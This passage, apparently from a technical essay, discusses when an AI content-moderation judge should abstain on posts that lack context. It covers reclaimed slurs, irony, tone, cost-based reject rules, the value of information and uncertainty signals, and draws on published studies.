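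A judge should abstain in these cases because the text fits an innocent story and a hostile one equally well, and the verdict depends on which is true. In the Hinglish test, for example, Yadav and Bhardwaj illustrate the misogynistic half of a pair with a sentence that means "She was called [slur]". They count it as a use of the slur, but it could just as easily be the start of a complaint. The language model marked two sentence patterns of this kind as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it, then gave the expected label because that was the only way to score. A judge that could abstain would have done better to do so after marking them borderline.

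A judge also shouldn't assume that a post is acceptable because it quotes someone else. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can disguise harmful content as counterspeech. A user who posts a new "quotation" about f-words every morning and never objects to any of them is probably not documenting abuse. A judge could detect this pattern from the user's recent posts, but not from a single one.

### Irony

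An ironic author imitates an attitude rather than quoting someone's words, usually without punctuation to mark the irony. Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, asked three students to find the ironic sentences in 3,020 Reddit comments. After giving a provisional answer, the students could request the thread or the linked web page, and they did so for 30 per cent of comments on average.

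One of those comments congratulated Senator Ted Cruz on a "talkathon" that made the Republicans look like "the sane ones". All three students wanted context. The comment came from a forum for conservatives, which suggested its author meant it. But the author's earlier comments repeatedly mocked Cruz, and all three students decided it was ironic. A judge that fetched only the forum's name would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

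The 30 per cent figure depends partly on how cautious the reader is, since one student asked for context on 12 per cent of comments and another on 56 per cent. The comments came mostly from forums about politics and religion, where irony may be more common than elsewhere. Still, reading the context led one student to withdraw 86 provisional judgments of irony. A simple classifier also made more mistakes on the comments for which students had wanted context. That classifier is long obsolete, but a modern judge that receives only the comment is missing the same information.

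Most uncertainty about irony shouldn't lead a judge of offensive speech to abstain. Sometimes the irony is obvious, as in "A gay couple moved in next door and they've already fixed my fence. The f-word menace must be stopped." The writer is mocking people who fear gay neighbours, and the written rule determines whether satire may include the slur. Sometimes the irony makes no difference. "Congratulations to the two f-words, I'm sure God is thrilled", posted under a wedding photo, is both sarcastic and an attack. This kind of abuse is common, and a judge that treats sarcasm as an excuse will let it through.

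A hostile neighbour could write "Great, another f-word on the school board" sarcastically, and a gay teacher could write it with delight. Both readings are plausible and lead to different verdicts, so the judge should abstain unless it has more context.

### Whether more context helps with irony

Seeing the conversation can make people notice more sarcasm without making them agree about it. In *Context vs. Human Disagreement in Sarcasm Detection*, Jang, Jakob and Frassinelli (2024) had volunteers write replies to 24 situations from the sitcom *Friends*. Other people judged 23 per cent of the replies sarcastic when they saw them alone, 42 per cent after reading a short piece of dialogue, and 46 per cent after reading a longer description of the scene. Agreement between raters was poor for the replies alone, with a kappa of 0.18, and fell to 0.13 with the dialogue and 0.10 with the longer description.

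When irony is possible, the missing fact is often more specific than "the conversation". Raters who saw the scene learned what had prompted the reply but still didn't know the person who wrote it. The researchers also chose scenes that tend to provoke sarcasm, so we can infer little about ordinary threads from the size of the increase.

Three small language models, the newest from 2019, also did better with context in this study. BERT's F1, averaged over sarcastic and sincere replies, rose from 0.36 to 0.54 with the short dialogue and to 0.55 with the long description. But Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025), in *MuSaG*, found that newer models did worse on 214 statements from satirical German television shows when given up to 15 seconds of what came before. The preceding sentences in a satirical show may be less useful than the comment a reply answers. Still, a builder can't assume that a model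 will make good use of context just because a person would.

The author's history may be more useful, as it was for the comment about Cruz. *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (2026) describes a system that detects sarcasm in Chinese comments partly from facts about each user's past behaviour. When the researchers removed these facts in turn, the user's past rate of sarcasm mattered most. Without it, the system took a habitually sarcastic user's comment, "This is truly genius", as sincere. Such a history shows only what a person usually does, and even a habitually sarcastic user is sometimes sincere.

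### The same post with and without its conversation

Three studies had people label the same posts for abuse with and without the preceding conversation, and their results seem to conflict. In *Toxicity Detection*, 13 of 250 verdicts changed, mostly towards toxic. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found that context nearly halved the share of tweets that people called abusive. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, found many changes in both directions.

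| Study | Posts | Context shown | Result with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxicity Detection* | 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages | Parent comment and thread title | 9 verdicts changed to toxic, 4 to not toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets posted in reply to others | All earlier tweets still available | Abusive share fell from 18 to 10 per cent |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit comments that contained a hate word or answered a comment containing one | Parent comment | About 12 per cent changed to hate, 9 per cent to not hate |

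The percentages for Yu and colleagues come from their table, which compares the labels hate, counterspeech and neutral. Their text gives some of the label changes in the wrong direction, but the examples agree with the table. "A brick is more effective" seemed neutral until annotators saw that it answered a comment about hitting a woman with a chair. "You're a sick person" seemed hateful until they saw that it rebuked an insult.

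Much of the conflict comes from how many posts looked abusive without context. People who saw the Wikipedia comments alone called only 11 of the 250 toxic. People who also saw the context called 4 of those 11 (36 per cent) non-toxic and 9 of the other 239 (4 per cent) toxic. On Twitter, people called 1,472 tweets abusive without context and 46 per cent fewer with it. The Wikipedia sample therefore had far fewer apparently abusive posts for context to clear. Context may have cleared them at similar rates on the two sites, but 11 comments are too few to be sure.

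The kind of abuse matters too. People on Twitter often swear at friends. Menini and colleagues found that swearing correlated strongly with the label "abusive" when annotators saw a tweet alone (0.77) and much less when they saw the thread (0.39). Their tweets may also have been milder than average, because deletions and account suspensions left them with only 38 per cent of the abusive tweets in an older dataset, compared with 55 per cent of the rest. The Reddit researchers searched for hate words, which turns up many arguments about hate and many posts that could be either an attack or a rebuke.

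The effect of the amount of context is harder to separate from the other differences. On Twitter, annotators called 12 per cent of tweets abusive when they saw one earlier tweet and 6 per cent when they saw six or more. Tweets from long threads looked less abusive even when shown alone, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because context reduced the number of abusive labels by 42 per cent in the shortest threads and by 56 per cent in the longest. More context is useful only if people read it, though, and *Toxicity Detection* reports that crowd-workers who were shown more of the thread tended to ignore it completely.

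Some of the label changes in all three studies are probably noise, because people don't label identically on two occasions even when they see the same thing. Different people labelled the two versions in the Wikipedia and Reddit studies, and in the Twitter study workers from the same pool labelled the second version about three months after the first.

A builder therefore can't rely on any of these studies for the rate of context-dependent posts and has to measure it on the platform's own posts. The studies do give a strong reason to send the parent comment to the judge by default. A judge that looks for context only when a post seems offensive will avoid wrongly flagging some friendly swearing, but it will never reconsider "A brick is more effective", which seems harmless on its own. Abstaining on every bland reply would be absurd. Researchers have tried to predict which comments depend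 on context, but including the parent comment in every prompt takes little extra compute.

### Tone of voice

A transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, which can distinguish a joke from a threat. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,954 short clips in English and Spanish. Three people listened to each clip and answered "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say" when asked whether it was toxic. All three agreed on 66 per cent of the clips, even though they could hear the speaker.

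Not all of the remaining third lacked context. After reviewing and discussing the difficult clips, the annotators gave only 40 a final label of "Cannot say", about 2 per cent of the total, and failed to agree on another 8. A judge that abstained whenever the first labels differed would have abstained about 14 times as often as the annotators did after discussion. People could resolve many of those disagreements from the clip itself.

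The 40 clips lack context in several ways. In one, a speaker swears at his listeners, and the annotators couldn't tell whether he was joking. In another, somebody describes a man as a "below average" n-word. The annotators were told not to infer the speaker's identity, so they couldn't decide whether this was a reclaimed use. They also had persistent trouble telling a speaker's own views from quotations and passages read aloud. The clips lasted only two to eight seconds and often cut people off, which probably increased the number of "Cannot say" labels.

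Bell and colleagues did not have people label the transcripts alone, so their figures don't show how much tone changes a verdict. They report, however, that many unclear clips became clearer when the annotators went back to the audio. Scott and colleagues made that comparison for sarcasm and found that people relied most on audio, then on text, then on video. Of the three, the models did best on text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had an F1 of 0.82 from the transcript and 0.67 from the audio, though it reached 0.87 with both.

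Results for models that process audio are mixed. In the study by Bell and colleagues, a classifier with access to the audio flagged none of the clips that the annotators had found impossible to decide, while a transcript-only version of it flagged some. But another transcript-only classifier also flagged none. *CLASH* (2026) reports that the audio model Qwen3-Omni changed its sarcasm scores more in response to tone when it didn't have the earlier dialogue, but did not become clearly better at telling sarcastic lines from sincere ones. Tone can settle a case for a human listener, but a builder should check that the AI judge can interpret tone before relying on the recording instead of abstaining.

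### A checklist of settling facts

An AI judge should name the missing fact before it abstains, and the platform should look first where that fact is easiest to find. The platform already has the parent comment, the picture and the recording, so it can send them to the judge with the post. The author's earlier posts take more work to search and raise privacy concerns. Sometimes only the author knows the fact. If nobody can supply it, the platform applies its rule for unclear intent.

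| Case | Fact that would settle it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Slur that may be reclaimed | Whether the author belongs to the group and, for some words, whether the audience does | The post; what the author has chosen to tell the platform; the author |
| Quotation without comment | Who said it first, and whether the author endorses it | The linked page or quoted post; the author's next posts; the author |
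| Unmarked lyric or line from a film | The source, and whether the author aimed it at anyone | A search for the line; attached music; the place where it appeared |
| Possible counterspeech | What the post answers | The parent comment |
| Short reply with an unclear target | Whom or what it refers to | The parent comment; the thread title |
| Possible irony | What the author really thinks of the target | The author's earlier posts; the thread; the forum, with caution |
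| Rough talk that may be friendly | How the two people know each other | Their earlier exchanges; the other person's reply; the other person |
| Transcript of speech | The tone, and what came before and after | The recording; a longer clip |
| Caption | What the picture shows | The picture |

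## Working out when abstaining costs less than deciding

Even when an AI judge can name the missing fact, guessing is sometimes better than looking for it. Looking takes somebody's time, and the platform has to do something with the post in the meantime. The choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The reject rule

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule. Let C_fn be the cost of leaving up a post that breaks it (a false negative), C_fp the cost of removing a harmless one (a false positive), and C_h the cost of human review. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of C_fn × p, and removing it has an expected cost of C_fp × (1 − p). The smaller of these is the decision risk, the expected cost of the best verdict available now. The judge should abstain when review costs less than that:

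C_h < the smaller of C_fn × p and C_fp × (1 − p)

C. K. Chow worked out the original version for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its simplest form, each error carries a penalty of 1 and each abstention a penalty of c, so the machine abstains whenever the probability p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. The machine can then decide whenever p is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96, so accurate probabilities matter most near the cut-offs.

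In moderation, missing a violation and wrongly removing a post are rarely equally bad. Yadav assigns a loss of 5 to a missed violation, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a review. If p is the probability that a post is a violation, the expected loss is 5p for leaving it up and 1 − p for removing it. These are equal when p is one-sixth, so a judge that had to decide would remove any post above that. A judge that can abstain and send the post to review should leave it up only when 5p is less than 0.5, so p is below 0.1, and remove it only when 1 − p is less than 0.5, so p is above 0.5. Between 0.1 and 0.5 it should abstain.

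| p | Cost of leaving up | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave up |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Remove or review |
| 0.70 | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Remove |

Review is worthwhile here for a post with a 15 per cent chance of breaking the rule, but not for one with an even chance, so a builder who sent reviewers only the posts nearest 0.5 would be choosing the wrong ones.

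The judge should abstain at probabilities from C_h/C_fn to 1 − C_h/C_fp, a range that narrows as the cost of review, C_h, rises. If a review cost 0.2, the judge would abstain from 0.04 to 0.8. At 0.8 it would abstain only from 0.16 to 0.2, and above five-sixths it would never abstain. Yadav tried several review costs, including 1. If a wrongful removal still cost 1 in that case, no post would have been worth reviewing.

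Most posts on a general platform fall well below the range. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful, using labels from trained native speakers on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022.

The rule also holds only if review settles the case. If the reviewer sees only the sentence the judge saw, the review adds 0.5 and the platform still faces the same doubt. At p = 0.3 the total is 0.5 + 0.7, or 1.2, which is worse than letting the judge decide. Abstaining is worthwhile only if the reviewer can learn something new or has the authority to choose between competing values.

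### What a missing fact is worth

Two posts can have the same p and need different treatment. Suppose the first is "You f-words are all the same", sent to three gay friends by someone the judge knows nothing about. Under the platform's rule, the joke is acceptable from a gay man and a violation from anyone else, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the author isn't gay. The decision risk is 0.7, the cost of removing the post. Learning the author's group would make p either 0 or 1 and reduce the decision risk to zero, so that fact is worth 0.7.

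The second post is the cartoon of the man shouting at garden gnomes. Everyone consulted has seen the drawing and knows who drew it, and 30 per cent still think it breaks the rule. Nothing else the judge could learn would change that share, so the decision risk stays at 0.7 and further information has no value.

The reject rule sends both posts to review because 0.5 is less than 0.7. Review makes sense for the joke if the reviewer can find out who wrote it. But a reviewer can only take a side on the cartoon, so the platform would do better to take a side once, in its written rule, and apply that rule to the next cartoon too.

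The value of information is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce decision risk:

value of information = decision risk now − average decision risk after the answer

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition, stated in gains instead of costs, and subtracts the cost of asking. A question is worth asking only if the result is positive.

Most facts are worth something between zero and the full decision risk. Suppose the author's earlier posts would raise p from 0.3 to 0.9 a quarter of the time and lower it to 0.1 otherwise. The judge would remove the post in the first case, at an expected cost of 0.1, and leave it up in the second, at an expected cost of 0.5. The weighted average is 0.4, compared with 0.7 without the earlier posts, so reading them is worth 0.3. Now suppose the thread's title would move p to 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability.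 Both are above one-sixth, so a judge that had to decide would remove the post either way, and reading the title is worth nothing even though it changes p.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds this distinction into a test of AI agents that question people before submitting a plan. Some hidden facts change the best plan, while those in matched control cases do not, so the test separates agents that recognize which facts matter from agents that ask about everything.

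A fixed confidence threshold can't make this distinction, because it would trigger a question about both the joke and the cartoon. Dong and colleagues compared such thresholds with a value-of-information method in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated possible answers to each question, re-estimated the probabilities after each answer, and asked the question with the highest net value. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the study used models from 2025 and did not test moderation. It also set the value of each outcome in advance, whereas a platform has to work out those values itself.

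A judge may be able to either ask a question or call a reviewer. *LAVOIR* (2026) describes a system that asks the most valuable question if its predicted value exceeds its cost. Otherwise, the system hands the case over if the chance of error exceeds the cost of handing it over, and decides the case itself if not. Checking in this order can lead the system to ask a question when calling a reviewer would cost less. Suppose reading the author's earlier posts is worth 0.3 and costs 0.2, so the system reads them. The total cost comes to 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.6, while a reviewer who could settle the case would cost 0.5. It is safer to compare the full costs of deciding, asking and reviewing before choosing one. *LAVOIR* also measures value as a rise in the probability of being right, so a builder whose errors have unequal costs would need to use decision risk instead.

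### What happens to the post in the meantime

When a judge abstains, the platform still has to show the post or hide it. While the case is pending, it can leave the post up, take it down, or hold a new post before anyone sees it. Abstaining is never neutral, because each of these choices favours somebody.

Suppose a fifth of the harm from each error builds up during the wait. Leaving the post up then adds a fifth of 5p, and hiding it adds a fifth of 1 − p. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives a general form of Chow's rule that allows for this by letting the harm from abstaining depend on the case's true class.

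| While the case waits | Total cost of abstaining at p = 0.3 | Range of p in which abstaining pays |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Post stays up | 0.80 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| Post is hidden | 0.64 | 0.135 to 0.375 |

Removing the joke immediately gives a loss of 0.70. Abstaining gives a smaller loss than that if the platform hides the post during the wait, and a larger one if it leaves the post up. If the probability that the post is offensive is below one-sixth, leaving it up during the wait gives a smaller loss than hiding it. When both kinds of error build up at the same rate, as they do here, the platform should treat a waiting post as the judge would if it had to decide.

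Leaving a post up until it is reviewed protects innocent posters, but the review may never come. Tonneau and colleagues checked their tweets again after five months and found 80 per cent of the hateful ones still online. They also simulated prompt review, with moderators starting on tweets that combined a high hate score with heavy engagement in the first ten minutes. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this would have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hateful tweets. Although these figures predate Twitter's change of ownership, they show that a builder should judge the harm of leaving posts up pending review by how long they actually wait and how many people see them.

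Taking the post down protects the target but harms the author. The platform would remove the student's record of the abuse shouted at him because it couldn't tell that he was quoting. If nobody reviews the case, that removal is also permanent. Meta's clause that it "may remove content" when a speaker's intention is unclear leads to the same result.

Holding a new post before publication spares the target without accusing the author of anything. A delay does little harm to a cartoon that will be just as funny tomorrow, but a reply in a fast conversation may be useless by then. Holding a post can also keep the missing evidence from appearing, because if the three friends never see the joke, they can't give the answer that might have shown how they took it.

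Tonneau and colleagues suggest reducing a post's visibility to limit exposure without removing the post. That suits the joke, because the friends can keep reading it while the platform stops recommending it to strangers. Reduced visibility does little for the couple with the f-word under their wedding photo, since they are the people most likely to see the word.

### Where the costs come from

Yadav's costs of 5, 1 and 0.5 are illustrative, and Yadav acknowledges that choosing them is a contested value judgment. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure such costs by asking social media users. They recruited 160 people, 24 of them for a pilot, and presented an imaginary platform's decisions about 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Some decisions were right, some were wrong, and in some cases the platform's software declined to decide and left the tweet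 to a human. Half the participants rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed using any numbers they liked, so they could give twice the number to a decision they found twice as bad. The researchers then rescaled each person's ratings to between −100 and 100.

| Decision | Average value |
|---|---|
| Hateful post correctly flagged | 18.15 |
| Harmless post correctly left alone | 36.32 |
| Harmless post wrongly flagged | −16.69 |
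| Hateful post missed | −28.08 |
| Case left to a human | −4.82 |

The paper contradicts itself about which mistake is worse. In its table, half the participants rated missed hate at −28.08 and wrongful flagging at −16.69, but the conclusion in the text is that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished. The other half, who used a fixed scale, also rated missed hate as worse, at −62.43 against −51.00. The conclusion would fit the gap between the ratings for getting a post right and getting it wrong, which is 53.01 for a harmless post and 46.23 for a hateful one. But Lammerts and colleagues don't make this comparison, so a builder who wants users' ratings of the errors themselves should rely on the table.

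Lammerts and colleagues then used these values to find the best abstention threshold for three older classifiers. They tested the classifiers on posts from the dataset used to train them and on posts from another source.

| How correct decisions count | Share rejected, familiar data | Share rejected, new data |
|---|---|---|
| They earn the values above | 0% | 0 to 4% |
| They earn nothing | 20 to 32% | 98 to 99.6% |

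The classifiers almost never abstain in the first row because even guessing is better than abstaining. If a post has an even chance of being hateful, flagging it has an average value of 0.73 and leaving it alone has one of 4.12, compared with −4.82 for abstaining. If correct decisions receive no credit, abstaining is best when the probability that a post is hateful is between roughly 0.17 and 0.71, assuming the probabilities are accurate. The classifiers' probabilities were poor on the new data, where the classifiers were right only about 63 per cent of the time and were often confident when wrong. The rejection rates near 99 per cent are therefore due more to weak models than to strict users.

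Lammerts and colleagues argue for the second row because they think preventing harm matters more than rewarding a platform for doing its job. That is reasonable, but it is another value judgment, and using the second row's values raises the rejection rate on familiar data from zero to as much as a third.

The value for leaving a case to a human, −4.82, is the least reliable of the five. Participants disagreed about it more than chance would predict. The paper also describes the post as visible while it waits in one passage and as unpublished in another, so it is unclear which situation the value measures. Finally, the researchers excluded replies and tweets with mentions or links because their context was unclear, but those are the posts for which a builder most needs the value.

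A company may count costs very differently from users. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, priced review by the reviewer's time and wages, and an error by the revenue they expected the company to lose when customers left. Review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. In the users' ratings, leaving the case to a human counted only 0.17 times as much as missed hate and 0.29 times as much as a wrongful flag. If both kinds of error cost the same, a well-calibrated yes-or-no judge has no reason to abstain at a ratio of 0.64, because its best verdict is wrong at most half the time, so deciding costs on average at most 0.5 times as much as an error.

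Bachar and colleagues nevertheless report large savings from sending selected cases to review. For GPT-4o mini on one set of texts, their method cut the cost from $127, when every answer was accepted without review, to $38. But their formula double-counts the saving from each error a reviewer catches, because it drops the charge for the error and then subtracts the same amount again. Counting each saving once would raise the $38 to about $123, using the prices that their totals imply.

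Neither set of weights comes from the couple who had the f-word posted under their photo, or from the student whose post disappeared. A builder could repeat the survey with people like them, using posts that lack context and telling them exactly what happens to each post during the wait. Running the rule with several sets of weights would then show which posts are treated differently depending on whose weights it uses.

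### The dispute over forced verdicts

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects to forced verdicts because they conceal ambiguity. Ambiguity collapse happens when a language model meets a term with several legitimate meanings and settles on one without the debate people would normally have. A rule against "attacks" on a group might or might not cover the gnome cartoon. If the judge must answer yes or no, it has to choose a meaning of "attack", and its answer then looks like a neutral application of the rule. The paper calls this "normative smuggling". It also describes a "loss of residuals", in which borderline cases disappear into clean categories and nobody notices that the categories fit badly.

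They argue that getting several models to agree wouldn't remove the problem, because the models might all make the same hidden choice. As one remedy, they describe running a case through several paraphrases of the same policy and returning it to the people who wrote the policy if the verdicts differ. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often these harms occur. They also accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful.

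The objection applies most directly to contested cases such as the cartoon. A forced verdict on the joke among friends hides a guess about who is speaking, but it also depends on a value choice about how bad each kind of mistake is. Yadav's weighting counts a missed attack five times as much as a wrongful removal, so the judge would remove a joke that has a 70 per cent chance of being harmless. Someone who is told only that their joke broke the rule wouldn't learn that.

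One argument for forcing verdicts is consistency. A single judge will usually read similar posts the same way, and the platform can find that reading and correct it. Separate reviewers may not agree, as Alipour and colleagues found when they examined Reddit moderators who reversed each other's decisions. Consistency is less valuable, though, if the same people always bear the mistakes. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, points out that even a system with 99.99 per cent accuracy would be troubling if its few errors fell mostly on LGBTQ people or racial minorities.

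Speed and cost also favour a verdict. Ordinary moderators spend about 10 to 30 seconds on a post, according to Huang, and an attack can spread while a post waits even briefly for review. Cost is a weaker reason than it may seem. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that enough human review to prevent 80 per cent of exposure to hateful tweets would cost about 1.3 per cent of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9 per cent for all eight languages they studied. But their estimate was for reviewing tweets that were likely to be hateful. Finding out who wrote a joke, or what a caption referred to, could take much longer.

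Huang takes a middle position by separating easy cases from hard ones. Easy cases have clear answers, and users are entitled to accurate, quick and transparent decisions on them. A case can be hard because its facts or context are complex, the rule is vague, rules conflict, or following the rule's wording would defeat its purpose. People may never agree on the right answer to a hard case, so Huang argues that the platform should justify its decision well and let users take part in reaching it. Kath and colleagues make the same distinction and have language models supply reasons to help human experts with the hard cases.

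This is a better guide than forcing every verdict or abstaining whenever there is doubt, but Huang's hard cases need dividing again, by whether more context would make them easy. One is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead", in which "Cheesehead" may be an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team or an old slur for a Dutch person. This case becomes easy once the judge knows who said it to whom. Another is the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, which Facebook removed under its rule on child nudity and later restored for its historical importance. That case was hard even though everybody knew what the picture showed.

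Huang's two remedies, justification and participation, suit different kinds of case. Justification suits the photograph, because somebody has to defend the choice between protecting children and showing the war. It can't help with "Cheesehead", because explaining a guess well doesn't make it more likely to be right. Participation can help there, because the author may know the missing fact.

A platform that can't afford to review every such post could therefore give a provisional verdict and state the assumption behind it. For example, it could say it removed the joke because it didn't know whether the author belonged to the group. It would then pay for a review only when an author replied. The drawback is that authors would have to supply the missing context themselves.

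## Choosing the signal that tells the judge to abstain

An AI judge can't check a verdict against the truth before giving it, so it needs to decide whether to abstain using a signal it can compute from what it already has. Most such signals come from general research on uncertainty, and researchers have usually tested them by how well they predict serious mistakes or disagreement among human raters. But a post can lack a decisive fact even when the raters agree and the judge makes no serious mistake.

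### Confidence and repeated answers

The cheapest signal is the judge's confidence. A builder can ask a language model to write down how sure it is, which gives its stated confidence, or can use the probability p that the model outputs for the verdict itself, which gives its native confidence. Yadav converts p into an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = 1 − |2p − 1|

The uncertainty score is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. A post with a p of 0.96 has a score of only 0.08, so a judge that used this signal would rule on it.

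*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) was an early test of this idea in content moderation. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues used classifiers built on BERT to compare two ways of choosing comments for human review. Classifier and reviewer together consistently performed better when the reviewer was sent the comments with scores nearest 0.5 than when the reviewer was sent those with the highest toxicity scores. But they assumed the reviewer was always right, and they warned that a classifier could be confidently wrong about reclaimed words and counterspeech.

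Yadav's newer audit found a more basic problem, which is that native confidence could not pick out the comments that divided raters most. On 142,658 comments, its AUROC for finding the most disputed quarter, judged by raters' votes, was 0.46, no better than chance. The model gave a toxicity probability of 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which only 59 per cent of raters called toxic. Stated confidence did somewhat better in Wawer and Chudziak's *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), where GPT-5.4-Nano's had an AUROC of 0.61 for finding the most disputed quarter of 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset.

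Even when confidence is low, it doesn't show which of the three reasons for doubt is responsible.

Another signal is how often the verdict changes when the judge is given the same post several times, with some randomness in its answers. Wawer and Chudziak took ten answers per post and got an AUROC of 0.64 from the rate of agreement. Grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups gave 0.67.

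Repeating the same query mainly detects a weak model, whose verdict depends partly on luck. It doesn't detect an assumption that the model makes every time. A judge that assumes anyone who writes the f-word is hostile will probably assume it on every repeat. Yadav's model barely changed its scores over five repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.009, even though its confidence didn't reflect the disagreement among raters.

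### Judges with different priorities

Wawer and Chudziak's main proposal was to run five copies of one model, each instructed to put a different concern first: preventing harm, cultural and situational context, community norms, free expression, or the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove the post and wrote a justification.

The researchers then compared the justifications as well as the verdicts. They used a language model to turn each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of each of the ten pairs of lists. If the average similarity was at least 0.72, they counted the reasoning as convergent, and otherwise as divergent. They counted the verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five matched. Combining the two classifications gave four states.

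| State | Justifications | Verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | 5–0 or 4–1 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | Different | 5–0 or 4–1 | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | 3–2 | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | 3–2 | 635 | 0.73 |

The four states found the most disputed posts with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for vote entropy, which measures only how evenly the votes split. They also outperformed a simpler measure of how much the justifications differed. That advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions, so it came from the copies' different priorities rather than from asking five times.

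The table also shows why a builder shouldn't defer every split. The copies split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so that policy would send more than three-quarters of them to people. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating decisions when the copies agree for similar reasons, but human raters disagreed more about those 41 posts than about the ones where the copies agreed for different reasons. With so few posts, the difference may be chance, but the result is a poor basis for letting the judge rule alone.

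The paper treats convergent disagreement as a sign of conflicting values. On this theory, if five copies of the judge describe a post in the same way but reach different verdicts, their priorities must explain the difference. That doesn't follow when all five lack the same fact. In one of the paper's examples, a user complains that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying "everything we built". The copies all noticed a reference to a group, degrading language and a political setting. Those that put harm or community norms first wanted to remove the post, and those that put free expression or the law first wanted to keep it. The paper doesn't report the verdict of the copy that put context first, though it must have broken the tie.

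"These people" might be the directors of a football club or the immigrants on the author's street. If the five copies had known which, they might all have kept the complaint about the directors and removed the one about the immigrants. Without knowing, each could fall back on its instructions. A copy told to prevent harm will tend to remove a doubtful post, while one told to protect speech will tend to keep it. They would then be disagreeing about what to do without the missing fact.

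Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the unclear reference and missing conversation could have contributed to the split, and that their method can't determine the cause. A builder can investigate by telling all five copies who "these people" are and seeing whether the split disappears.

### Spread across sub-questions

Yadav asked one judge ten questions in a single request, instead of asking several judges the same question. The judge answered each of the ten with a probability. One question was whether the comment was toxic. Six were about particular kinds of toxicity: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. The other three were whether the comment was sarcastic, used coded language or targeted a person.

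Yadav calculated the spread by averaging the binary entropies of the answers to the six questions about kinds of toxicity. An answer's entropy is 1 when its probability is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. If a comment has an even chance of being an insult and an even chance of being an identity attack, but is certainly not any of the other four, its spread is 2/6, or 0.33. A high spread means the comment is borderline for several kinds of toxicity.

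This signal was much better than native confidence at identifying disputed comments, with an AUROC of 0.75, but native confidence was better at reducing the consequences of mistakes.

| How the judge chooses posts to defer | AUROC for finding disputed comments (higher is better) | Average cost across all levels of coverage (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Native confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread across sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
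| At random | 0.50 | 0.546 |

The reversal happens because some mistakes carry larger penalties than others. With the penalties Yadav chose, reviewing a comment has no benefit when half the raters call it toxic, and the most benefit when about one-sixth do.

Native confidence defers comments with a p near 0.5, which worked because the model's probabilities were too high. When the model gave 0.5, only about 24 per cent of raters called the comment toxic, which is not far from one-sixth. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, deferring the comments nearest 0.5 gave a loss of 0.554, slightly worse than deferring at random. Ranking the comments by decision risk, using the corrected probabilities, gave a loss of 0.505, nearly identical to that of the original native confidence.

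A builder with well-calibrated probabilities should therefore use decision risk directly, as the reject rule does, rather than rely on two errors cancelling out. Native confidence also achieved only about a third of the possible reduction in loss relative to random deferral. Perfect knowledge of the raters' votes would have reduced the loss to 0.417.

How well the spread worked also depended on the dataset. On 7,599 comments from a different platform, labelled for hate speech rather than toxicity, its AUROC for finding disputes was 0.52. Yadav attributes this to the six questions, which matched the categories in the first dataset but not the reasons people disagreed in the second. The spread of the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets supports this, since its AUROC was only 0.52 even on the first dataset.

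Wawer and Chudziak got their 0.72 on posts from the hate-speech dataset where the spread failed, but they used a different sample and model, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a builder choosing a signal for contested hate speech has more reason to start with differently instructed judges, and should test any set of sub-questions on the platform's own disputes before using it.

### Conformal sets and unstable actions

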